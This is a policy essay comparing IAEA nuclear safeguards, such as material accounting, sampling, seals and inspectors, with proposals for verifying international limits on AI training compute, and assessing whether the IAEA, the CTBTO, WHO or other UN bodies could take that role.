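Nuclear material accounting starts with the plant operator, who divides the plant into areas, records all material that enters or leaves each one, and takes a physical inventory at intervals. The amount at the start, plus receipts and minus shipments, should equal the amount at the end. The state passes the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against their own measurements.

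In a plant that handles nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, the recorded amount never exactly matches the measured amount, because every measurement has some error. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*, and the IAEA tests whether measurement error can explain it. Accounting is simpler at most reactors and fuel stores, where the material stays in separate items that inspectors can count and identify.

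How thoroughly inspectors check depends on the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How often they check depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

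Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Some seals log every opening electronically, while others are single-use and carry unique markings. A broken seal or a gap in the footage does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

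Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. They look for items that are empty, fake or missing only part of their contents. The glossary also lists ways to deceive them, such as installing dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

### The same tools in a data centre

Of the nuclear inspectors' tools, the inventory transfers best to AI compute. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could count them one by one, as they count fuel assemblies in a store, and operators couldn't blame a shortfall on measurement error, as they might at a plant that handles powder. If the register assigned each serial number to one site, operators couldn't hide a shortfall by borrowing chips for the day. Inspectors would have to read the numbers electronically as well as on the casing, because an operator could pass off an old chip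 in a new server as a new one, much like a dummy fuel assembly. Operators also replace broken chips and sell old ones, so they would have to report changes constantly.

Governments would have to decide what counts as a significant quantity of chips, because physics does not set one. They would choose a number of training operations and a time limit, then work out how many chips that takes. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, and one of 10²⁴ needs about 320. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set level. Those levels run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so a significant quantity could be anything from about 320 to 320,000 chips.

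The timeliness goal would depend on how long a forbidden training run takes. If the chips could finish one in 90 days, inspectors who visited once a year might arrive months too late, and the developer could have copied the model many times by then.

Seals would work well on chips that an agreement required to stay switched off. They would be a nuisance on working servers, which technicians open to replace failed parts. Inspectors could still seal their own monitoring equipment, but they can't tell from a seal what software is running on the sealed machine.

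Cameras have the same limitation. They would record servers arriving and leaving, but a hall full of chips looks the same whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) does, however, rate video inspections of data centres as relatively established, including remote walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera.

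Monitoring heat output, a less familiar nuclear tool, might be more useful. At some research reactors, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, which can reveal undeclared production of nuclear material. Data centres also turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so meters on the power supply and cooling system could show roughly how hard the chips had worked. Inspectors could then compare this with the jobs the company had declared.

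Swiping surfaces for traces would be useless.

### Krawec's mapping of 24 tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, made a more systematic comparison. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and sorted them by where the information comes from: the state itself, the agency's work in the field, or other sources such as news reports. For each tool, she looked for one counterpart in monitoring compute and one in monitoring model development. She then considered how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

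Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible. Twice a day, the IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. An AI version could track new models, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

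Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA some trade data that their agreements do not require, and AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. Krawec would like the companies to also report incidents, detailed safety test results and summaries of their compute use. This could start soon, but companies would decide what to leave out.

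Hardware inventories get a low rating because no existing body has the power to demand them, although listing the chips in a building is technically easy.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would detect. The public database is easy to start because it relies on existing disclosures, but a developer with a secret project would disclose as little as possible. Compulsory inventories would provide much better evidence, but they need the most political agreement. The ratings also give little support for using the IAEA itself. Researchers could build the database without the agency, which would need new powers to demand an inventory.

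Krawec's best argument for borrowing from the IAEA is that the agency combines its tools. Its analysts compare a state's reports with inspection results and open sources, so a false declaration has to match evidence the state does not control to escape notice. An AI inspectorate could do the same with chip makers' sales records, electricity bills and company declarations.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

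Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and inspectors want to know whether any are missing. The IAEA estimates the size of its samples with this formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, N the number on the list, d the number missing, and β the acceptable probability that the sample includes none of the missing items. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.05. If 1,000 chips are missing, each random pick has a 1 per cent chance of selecting one of them. After 300 picks, the chance of having selected none of them is about 5 per cent.

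| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chips to check for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The formula is a good approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three items in the cases that matter for safeguards.

Checking plutonium can require a larger sample than checking chips. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, four missing cans would make up a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to measure 528 cans to have the same chance of noticing. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a small sample is enough to detect their removal.

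The calculation assumes that the company's list is complete, and a secret data centre would not be on it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which concentrated on the largest sites and has located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, still have no known owner.

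Satellites can find large data centres. In the one study Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may detect more sites than the program did, but a state that deliberately hides its sites may be harder to detect than the companies in the sample, which were not trying to hide theirs.

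A developer in one country can rent computing time in another, so inspectors could find every chip in its place and still not know who had used it. They would need the cloud company's customer records to find out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to their customers, but classes them as novel.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they compute, because the same 10,000 chips could forecast the weather or train a model to attack computer networks.

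### Checking what the chips have done

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed making chips keep a record for inspectors, and most later work on this problem builds on it. During training, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. At random moments, about every ten days on average, built-in software would save that slice to the owner's storage and calculate a *hash*, a short code that in practice only that slice could produce. An inspector would later read the hash and ask the owner for the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to it. Re-running parts of the training would show whether this history was genuine, and the owner could keep the details confidential.

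Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of chips, because each large run uses many chips. They would look for physical tampering, since an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in security, but doing so would probably damage the chip. Owners who did not want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips to a neutral site.

Besides a list of serial numbers, Shavit's plan would require chip makers to build in the logging software and prevent owners from replacing it, and someone to track every new chip from the factory. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one.

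*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several independent checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Chips could log their own activity. Separate devices could record the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared work. The other three checks rely on people: protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by national agencies.

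The checks that rely on people could start soonest and are closest to what nuclear inspectors know, but nobody can say how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues think someone could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done. For example, engineers still need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and tests that detect data faked to fool an inspector.

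Some newer work tries to avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world. This is attractive for rival states because each may distrust chips the other has made or modified. But someone must still compare the recordings with the company's account, and the method does not address undeclared sites.

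Ordinary inspection visits are the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as currently deployable, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The review also cites an auditing scheme whose highest level, intended to catch active deception, would add destructive tests of hardware samples and constant monitoring. The scheme's designers considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

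Koopmanschap and Barten found on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals they compared. The proposals contain more measures for stopping cheating at known sites than for finding unknown ones. This is partly reasonable, because only a known site can be switched off if its records make no sense. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began. These judgements concern technical feasibility; Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess whether governments or companies would accept such controls.

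### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The most serious objection to auditing compute is that compute tracks a model's abilities much less closely than the mass of plutonium tracks the ability to make a bomb. A skilled weapon designer may need somewhat less than 8 kg, but that requirement does not fall tenfold every two years, as the compute needed for a given AI ability can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly treats training compute as a stand-in. Ideally, governments would restrict a model based on evidence of whether it is safe, but the science of AI safety is not yet good enough for that.

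Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous ability, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a compute limit has to fall over time to keep covering it. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but wrote that this threshold was meant to rise so that it affected only a few frontier models. A rising threshold would stop covering an ability just as more developers could afford it. Setting the initial level also involves guesswork, because researchers could not reliably predict what a model could do from the scale of its training, as Shavit noted in 2023.

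A dangerous ability can also spread without another large training run. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model's weights without being detected and run the model on consumer chips, which the proposed monitoring would not cover. Even if an inspectorate perfectly supervised training at the leading companies, it might do little to limit access to a model whose weights had been released or stolen.

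One argument for the feasibility of auditing compute is that training a frontier model still takes a large site. The 32,000 chips that could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would fill a data centre well above the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. Belfield adds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three suppliers at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 makers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment.

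The reply is right for now, but perhaps not for long. If the same ability needed only a fifth of the compute, about 6,400 chips would be enough, and satellites might not detect them. A patient developer could spread the original run over a year on about 8,000 chips, though the model would no longer be at the frontier when it was finished. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites would fail before the monitoring of known chips. Auditing compute is therefore a reasonable way to supervise the few companies at the frontier, but a poor way to stop a known ability from spreading.

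### Could the same inspectors do it?

The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, who estimated that an AI inspectorate would need about 232. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a goal of catching 90 per cent of training runs of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of finishing. Meeting that goal would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, and Shavit expected each inspector to carry out at least 1,000 a year.

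The estimate gives a useful order of magnitude but is probably optimistic. It depends on chips with logging software that does not yet exist at scale. The number of inspections rises with the world's total computing power and falls as the threshold goes up. With 20.2 million chips as fast as Shavit assumed, the same guarantee would require about 470 inspectors. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ operations would require roughly ten times that number. The estimate also leaves out the staff needed to analyse the logs and re-run the training.

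IAEA inspectors have skills that an AI inspectorate would need. They know how to negotiate access with reluctant managers and how to do their work while protecting commercial secrets. They are also careful with evidence. For example, they take swipe samples in teams of at least two, with only one person handling the cloth, and they may first swipe their own hands and clothes to check for contamination they brought with them. Inspectors who remove a memory device from a data centre would have to be just as careful, so that the company could not later claim they had altered it.

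Drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence is harder to teach, and the agency has decades of practice at it. Its statisticians set in advance an acceptable false-alarm rate, typically around 1 per cent, and a required probability of detecting a real loss. The agency also words its findings carefully. Its conclusion for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, quoted in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, covers only material "in selected facilities". An AI inspectorate that checked some American and Chinese data centres would likewise have to avoid vouching for the rest.

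The IAEA has some relevant experience with hardware. It has outside experts test its cameras and seals for weaknesses, encrypts the data these devices send, and has procedures for equipment that it shares with a plant operator. Engineers who do this work could help design tamper-proof boxes and power meters for data centres.

Nuclear inspectors would be much less able to judge the chips themselves. Finding a hidden function in a processor with billions of transistors, or software altered to report false logs, takes specialised computer security skills. Evaluating models takes different skills, because the tester must get a model to show abilities that its developer may have trained it to hide, and decide whether the results would help a real attacker. A physicist who can measure plutonium through the wall of a container has no particular advantage at this. Retrained inspectors might manage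 an AI inspection team well, but most of its technical members would have to come from chip companies, AI laboratories or the government institutes that already test models.

### Using AI is not the same as inspecting it

The IAEA's safeguards department uses AI to pick out relevant open-source information and to review surveillance footage, which might suggest that the agency already has staff with AI expertise. In January 2025 it invited 30 outside specialists to a workshop on what else AI could do. The summary, IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), suggests using AI to predict when cameras will fail and to search large collections of documents and images. It rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

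This work gives the staff useful experience of how AI fails. The workshop summary warns that language models invent plausible answers and that forged images and documents could mislead analysts. An AI inspectorate could also use the same software to search its footage of data centres.

But the department mostly needs tools for narrow tasks, and the workshop summary often favours small, simple models because they are cheaper and easier to check. A team can become very good at training software to recognise a moving fuel container without learning how to test whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack. The summary also states that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", an outdated view that would be a poor starting point for judging what the newest models can do.

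## Do these bodies include and hold the trust of the states that matter for AI?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, and most of the chips, chip factories and leading AI laboratories are in about a dozen places. The United States and China build the most capable models. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan, and South Korea makes most of the memory used with them. The Gulf states are building some of the largest new data centres.

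The table shows what each state has accepted. "Full" safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, "voluntary" ones cover only the civilian plants that the state offers, and "listed sites" are facilities named in an agreement. The test-ban entries come from the signature record in CTBTO's annual report for 2025. "IHR" means that WHO's regulations require the state to report dangerous health events.

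| State | IAEA | Test-ban treaty | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member; voluntary | Signed, not ratified | Says it left in January 2026; WHO disagrees |
| China | Member; voluntary | Signed, not ratified | Member; IHR |
| Taiwan | Not a member; special arrangement | Not a signatory | Not a member |
| South Korea | Member; full, with Additional Protocol | Ratified | Member; IHR |
| Japan | Member; full, with Additional Protocol | Ratified | Member; IHR |
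| Netherlands | Member; full, with Additional Protocol | Ratified | Member; IHR |
| United Kingdom | Member; voluntary | Ratified | Member; IHR |
| France | Member; voluntary | Ratified | Member; IHR |
| India | Member; listed sites | Not signed | Member; IHR |
| United Arab Emirates | Member; full, with Additional Protocol | Ratified | Member; IHR |
| Saudi Arabia | Member; full, no Additional Protocol | Not signed | Member; IHR |
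| Israel | Member; listed sites | Signed, not ratified | Member; IHR, but rejected the 2024 amendments |
| Russia | Member; voluntary | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Member; IHR |

Only South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates have accepted most of what all three bodies ask of their members, and none of them builds the most capable models. The United States and China have accepted much less.

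### Why the nuclear powers accept only voluntary safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. Its safeguards are meant to stop other countries from turning civilian material into bombs. The treaty does not require safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, because applying them to countries that may lawfully have bombs would prove very little.

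The five accepted some inspection anyway, at first for commercial reasons. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and might expose trade secrets, and that their American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three followed over the next two decades. Each state gives the agency a list of eligible plants and can remove plants from it. The agency chooses which to inspect, usually only a few, because it would rather spend its money where a discovery would matter.

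This exemption is tolerable in the nuclear case because the treaty's main aim was to prevent new nuclear powers. The most dangerous AI models, however, will probably appear first in the United States or China, so other governments would have good reason to refuse an AI agreement that exempted those two.

The IAEA also has little experience of checking one great power on behalf of another. Washington and Moscow verified limits on each other's nuclear arsenals under bilateral treaties, using their own inspectors. The United States and China might well prefer to do the same for AI.

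### Taiwan

Taiwan, as the Republic of China, was a founding member of the IAEA and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The UN transferred China's seat to Beijing in October 1971, and the IAEA's Board did the same on 9 December. Three days earlier, Taiwan, the United States and the agency had signed a safeguards agreement covering American nuclear material and equipment. A 1969 agreement covered a Canadian-designed research reactor. Taiwan and the agency kept applying both agreements after Taiwan lost its membership. Taiwan later accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol too, and the agency, which calls the island "Taiwan, China", reports on its nuclear material each year.

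American leverage contributed a lot to the arrangement's success. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor technology, fuel and arms, but it still explored nuclear weapons in secret. Inspectors found irregularities in the 1970s, but American pressure stopped the work, both then and again in 1988 after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected.

In principle, the same arrangement would work for chips. The United States, Taiwan's authorities and an inspecting body could agree that TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, would report how many AI chips left its factories and who bought them. Taiwan would not need to join any organisation or be recognised as a state. The United States again has leverage, because TSMC uses American equipment and design software and makes chips for American companies.

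The politics would be harder than in 1971. The IAEA had already signed its agreement with Taiwan by then, while a new one would need approval from a Board on which China sits. China might refuse to accept any new agreement with Taiwan, or insist on signing on Taiwan's behalf. Taiwan would also be giving details of its most valuable industry to an organisation in which China has a vote and it has none. It would probably be easier to collect much of the same information from the American companies that design and sell the chips.

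WHO has been less accommodating to Taiwan. It invited Taiwan to attend the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when Taiwan's relations with Beijing were better, but has not done so since.

### Companies without a seat

The members of all three bodies are states, but companies own most frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no vote at the IAEA and no direct obligations to it. The same is true of TSMC and of ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. A member state can only promise to make its companies comply.

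Private ownership of AI developers is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because private utilities own many nuclear plants too. But a nuclear plant cannot run without a government licence, which gives the state strong leverage over its owner. Governments would need to pass laws to get comparable leverage over an AI developer. Until then, access would depend on the company's goodwill, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

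### The test ban and the return of nuclear threats

The table includes five of the nine states that still block the test-ban treaty. Eight states blocked it until Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Russia presented the withdrawal as matching the position of the United States, which had never ratified the treaty.

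In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous, according to an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press. Losey (2025) found in *Experts* that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

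The United States has meanwhile been working on its own ability to detect secret nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled test, in which a large underground space muffles the shaking. The United States alleges that China is secretly testing this way. On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty might help settle the matter if the treaty were in force, but neither country has ratified it.

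Technical cooperation among the three powers has survived their disputes surprisingly well. All three still sit in the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, which in 2025 certified an infrasound station in China and recertified an American radionuclide station after a change at the site. Rivals can apparently keep sharing measurements while accusing each other of cheating, at least when the measurements don't commit them to anything. That is mildly encouraging for a shared AI data service but offers little evidence about an inspectorate.

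### The American exit from WHO

President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the United States announced that it had left on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The US health department's fact sheet, *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, attributes the withdrawal to WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. The government ended all its funding for WHO, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in WHO's committees and technical working groups.

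WHO does not accept that the United States has left. Its constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current year. It has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes no longer flying at WHO* puts these at $130.3 million for each year, while other reports give a total of up to $280 million. The State Department has refused to pay, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*.

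In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the United States has not paid what it owes. This implies that the United States is still a member, although it says it has left. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026) describes a precedent. Seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, and WHO listed them as inactive. When they came back a few years later, WHO let them pay a fraction of what they owed and did not make them reapply. A future American government could perhaps return as easily.

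For now, the legal dispute makes no practical difference to AI work. If WHO wanted to test whether American models could help someone make a pathogen, it would have to approach the companies without their government's support. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* notes that Trump's order also stated that the United States would not be bound by the revised health regulations. An AI reporting duty added to those rules would therefore not cover the United States, the country with the most to report. Argentina has also announced its withdrawal, and the Assembly took note of this without settling whether it is lawful.

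### Money and staff

The American exit made WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that in May WHO was still $420 million short of the reduced budget, and that members had not paid more than $184 million of their 2025 dues. By 13 March 2026, 2,507 staff had left, about half of them because WHO had abolished their posts. WHO's fund for the first response to an outbreak held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

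China now pays the most in compulsory dues to WHO, but its voluntary giving remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Voluntary contributions made up most of the money WHO lost when the United States left. By the American government's figures, the United States had given an average of about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions and about $111 million in dues. WHO's members plan to raise compulsory dues to cover half of the base budget by 2030–31.

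The CTBTO is much smaller and in better shape. Its 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. Converted to dollars at the Commission's fixed exchange rate, the total is the same as in 2025 before inflation. It had 325 staff at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year earlier. But by then it had collected only about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with roughly 94 per cent the year before, and 104 of its 187 signatories had paid in full. It also has ageing stations to replace.

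The IAEA has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year and about 2,500 staff. The United States, its largest contributor, pays about a quarter of the dues, so an American exit would hurt the IAEA as badly as the American exit from WHO hurt WHO. The IAEA depends on donors for most of its security work, and in September 2026 Guterres asked its members for more predictable funding for technical cooperation as well. None of the three bodies could take on an AI inspectorate without new money, and WHO could hardly take on even a small AI office.

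### What happened in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not been able to do so since the attacks.

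Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into any of the bombed sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors after a second war began on 28 February 2026. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports that Grossi told the General Conference in September that inspectors had carried out one inspection in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant. They returned to Bushehr that month. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

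Iran and four Western states blame each other for the halt in IAEA inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling in a joint statement to the Board in November, and said they saw no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. According to the Iranian state broadcaster's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim. Iran still accepts that it has safeguards obligations, but will not discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again.

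Iranian officials have also turned on Grossi personally. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused him of passing information to Iran's enemies and becoming one of their instruments, as Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports. Whether or not the charge is true, the fear behind it is easy to understand. The United States had recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran complained to the agency about the offer, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An inspector's map of nuclear sites is useful to anyone planning an air strike, and a register of the world's largest data centres would be too.

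The agency still has standing in some places. It resolved its old questions about Syria's nuclear activities in cooperation with the new government there, and Russia and Ukraine have agreed to seven local truces that it arranged so that engineers could repair the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Even so, the head of Rosatom complained in September that the agency records attacks on nuclear plants without naming who is responsible. If it named those responsible, it would probably lose the trust of one side or the other.

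### Did detection work?

Defenders of the IAEA can reply that it did its job in Iran by measuring the stockpile and reporting the breaches to its Board, and that the failure was the politicians'. Before the bombing, Wasil (2024) had argued much the same in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, writing that inspectors can give governments facts they trust but enforcement depends on the great powers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, weakened after the United States left it. Wasil also cites the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, while Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

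Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in 2025, during the bombing of Iran. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, and that this did not prevent a war. He still likes the idea of an IAEA for AI. Like Belfield, he thinks chip supply would be easier to monitor than nuclear supply, and he expects rivals could agree on minimum standards against risks that nobody wants. But he concludes that such a body would not be enough, because it could not tell governments what to do about a country that broke the rules.

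The defence is mostly right about the period before June 2025, though dissidents, not inspectors, first exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Brundage also notes that the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. The defence has been much weaker since June 2025. Once inspectors were kept out for political reasons, detection failed too, and the agency lost track of material it had measured to the nearest hundred grams.

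The enforcement problem would be worse for AI. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two states most likely to build a dangerous model, could each veto any punishment. A finding against one of them could still embarrass it or persuade the other to stop complying, but neither would amount to enforcement.

There might also be very little time to act on a finding. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it cheated. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes to an AI system could conceivably be hours or even minutes, though he says nobody knows yet. The IAEA's Board normally meets five times a year.

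## Which other UN bodies already claim AI, and who resists them?

Any role in AI that governments gave the IAEA, the CTBTO or WHO would add to a large amount of existing UN work on AI. The UN system's catalogue of its own AI projects listed 729 in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Many of the agencies listed only use AI or, like WHO, study it in their own sector. ITU, UNESCO and the UN Secretariat in New York claim broader roles.

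### Who claims what

| Body | Basis of its claim | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Resolution 214 of 2022; later resolutions on standards (2024) and development (2025) | Technical standards, training, the AI for Good summit |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | Ethical advice, reviews of countries' readiness |
| UN technology office | Decisions of the General Assembly | Policy advice, support for the two bodies below |
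| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 2025 | A yearly report on the evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | A yearly meeting open to all governments |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | A committee of UN agencies | Coordination of more than 60 UN bodies |

ITU has already expanded beyond its original business of international telecommunications. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that defends the open internet, notes in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) that ITU has moved into information technology and internet studies since 1998. Unlike the IAEA and WHO, ITU also has a membership category for companies. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to it, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), though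 only governments vote.

ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) gives it a fairly narrow role in AI. ITU is to stay "within its mandate and core competencies" as it continues its work on AI related to telecommunications, such as studies of how AI can make networks more efficient, and encourages the networks that AI services need. The resolution also supports AI for Good, a programme that ITU has run since 2017 to find practical uses of AI. The resolution does not mention governance, regulation or ethics.

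ITU now does much more than that. By its own count, it has over 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in progress. Many concern telecoms, but one study group is working on security threats to AI agents and ways to establish an agent's identity. ITU also teaches a course on AI governance, in which officials draft five-year national plans. It was first held in October 2025, with participants from 33 countries. Such a course would be hard to justify under Resolution 214 alone, but ITU bases all this work on several ITU and UN resolutions.

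UNESCO's claim rests on ethics. Its 2021 recommendation covers subjects from privacy to the environment, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation needs only a simple majority. Each member must then put it before the responsible national authorities, but it isn't binding. UNESCO has since helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to apply it. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

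The Secretariat's claim is the most general, which fits the division of labour between the UN and its specialised agencies that the International Court of Justice described in 1996. In 2024 governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan that called for an expert panel and a regular discussion of AI governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports both jointly with ITU and UNESCO.

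The Scientific Panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The Panel summarises research on non-military AI and does not tell governments what to do. It held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and planned to present its first report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak, but it cannot make rules.

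The Inter-Agency Working Group is responsible for coordinating the UN bodies that claim a role in AI, and two of the main ones, ITU and UNESCO, lead it. The group has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and helped to build a public database of more than 800 projects, which makes overlaps easier to see. But each agency still answers to its own members, and the group has no obvious way to make an agency stop a project.

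In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN system, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn, but it was still a proposal at the end of the year. Chinese officials present it as a complement to the UN and a way to share AI with developing countries. It could compete with ITU for training and access projects, but the US government would be unlikely to give it access to American laboratories.

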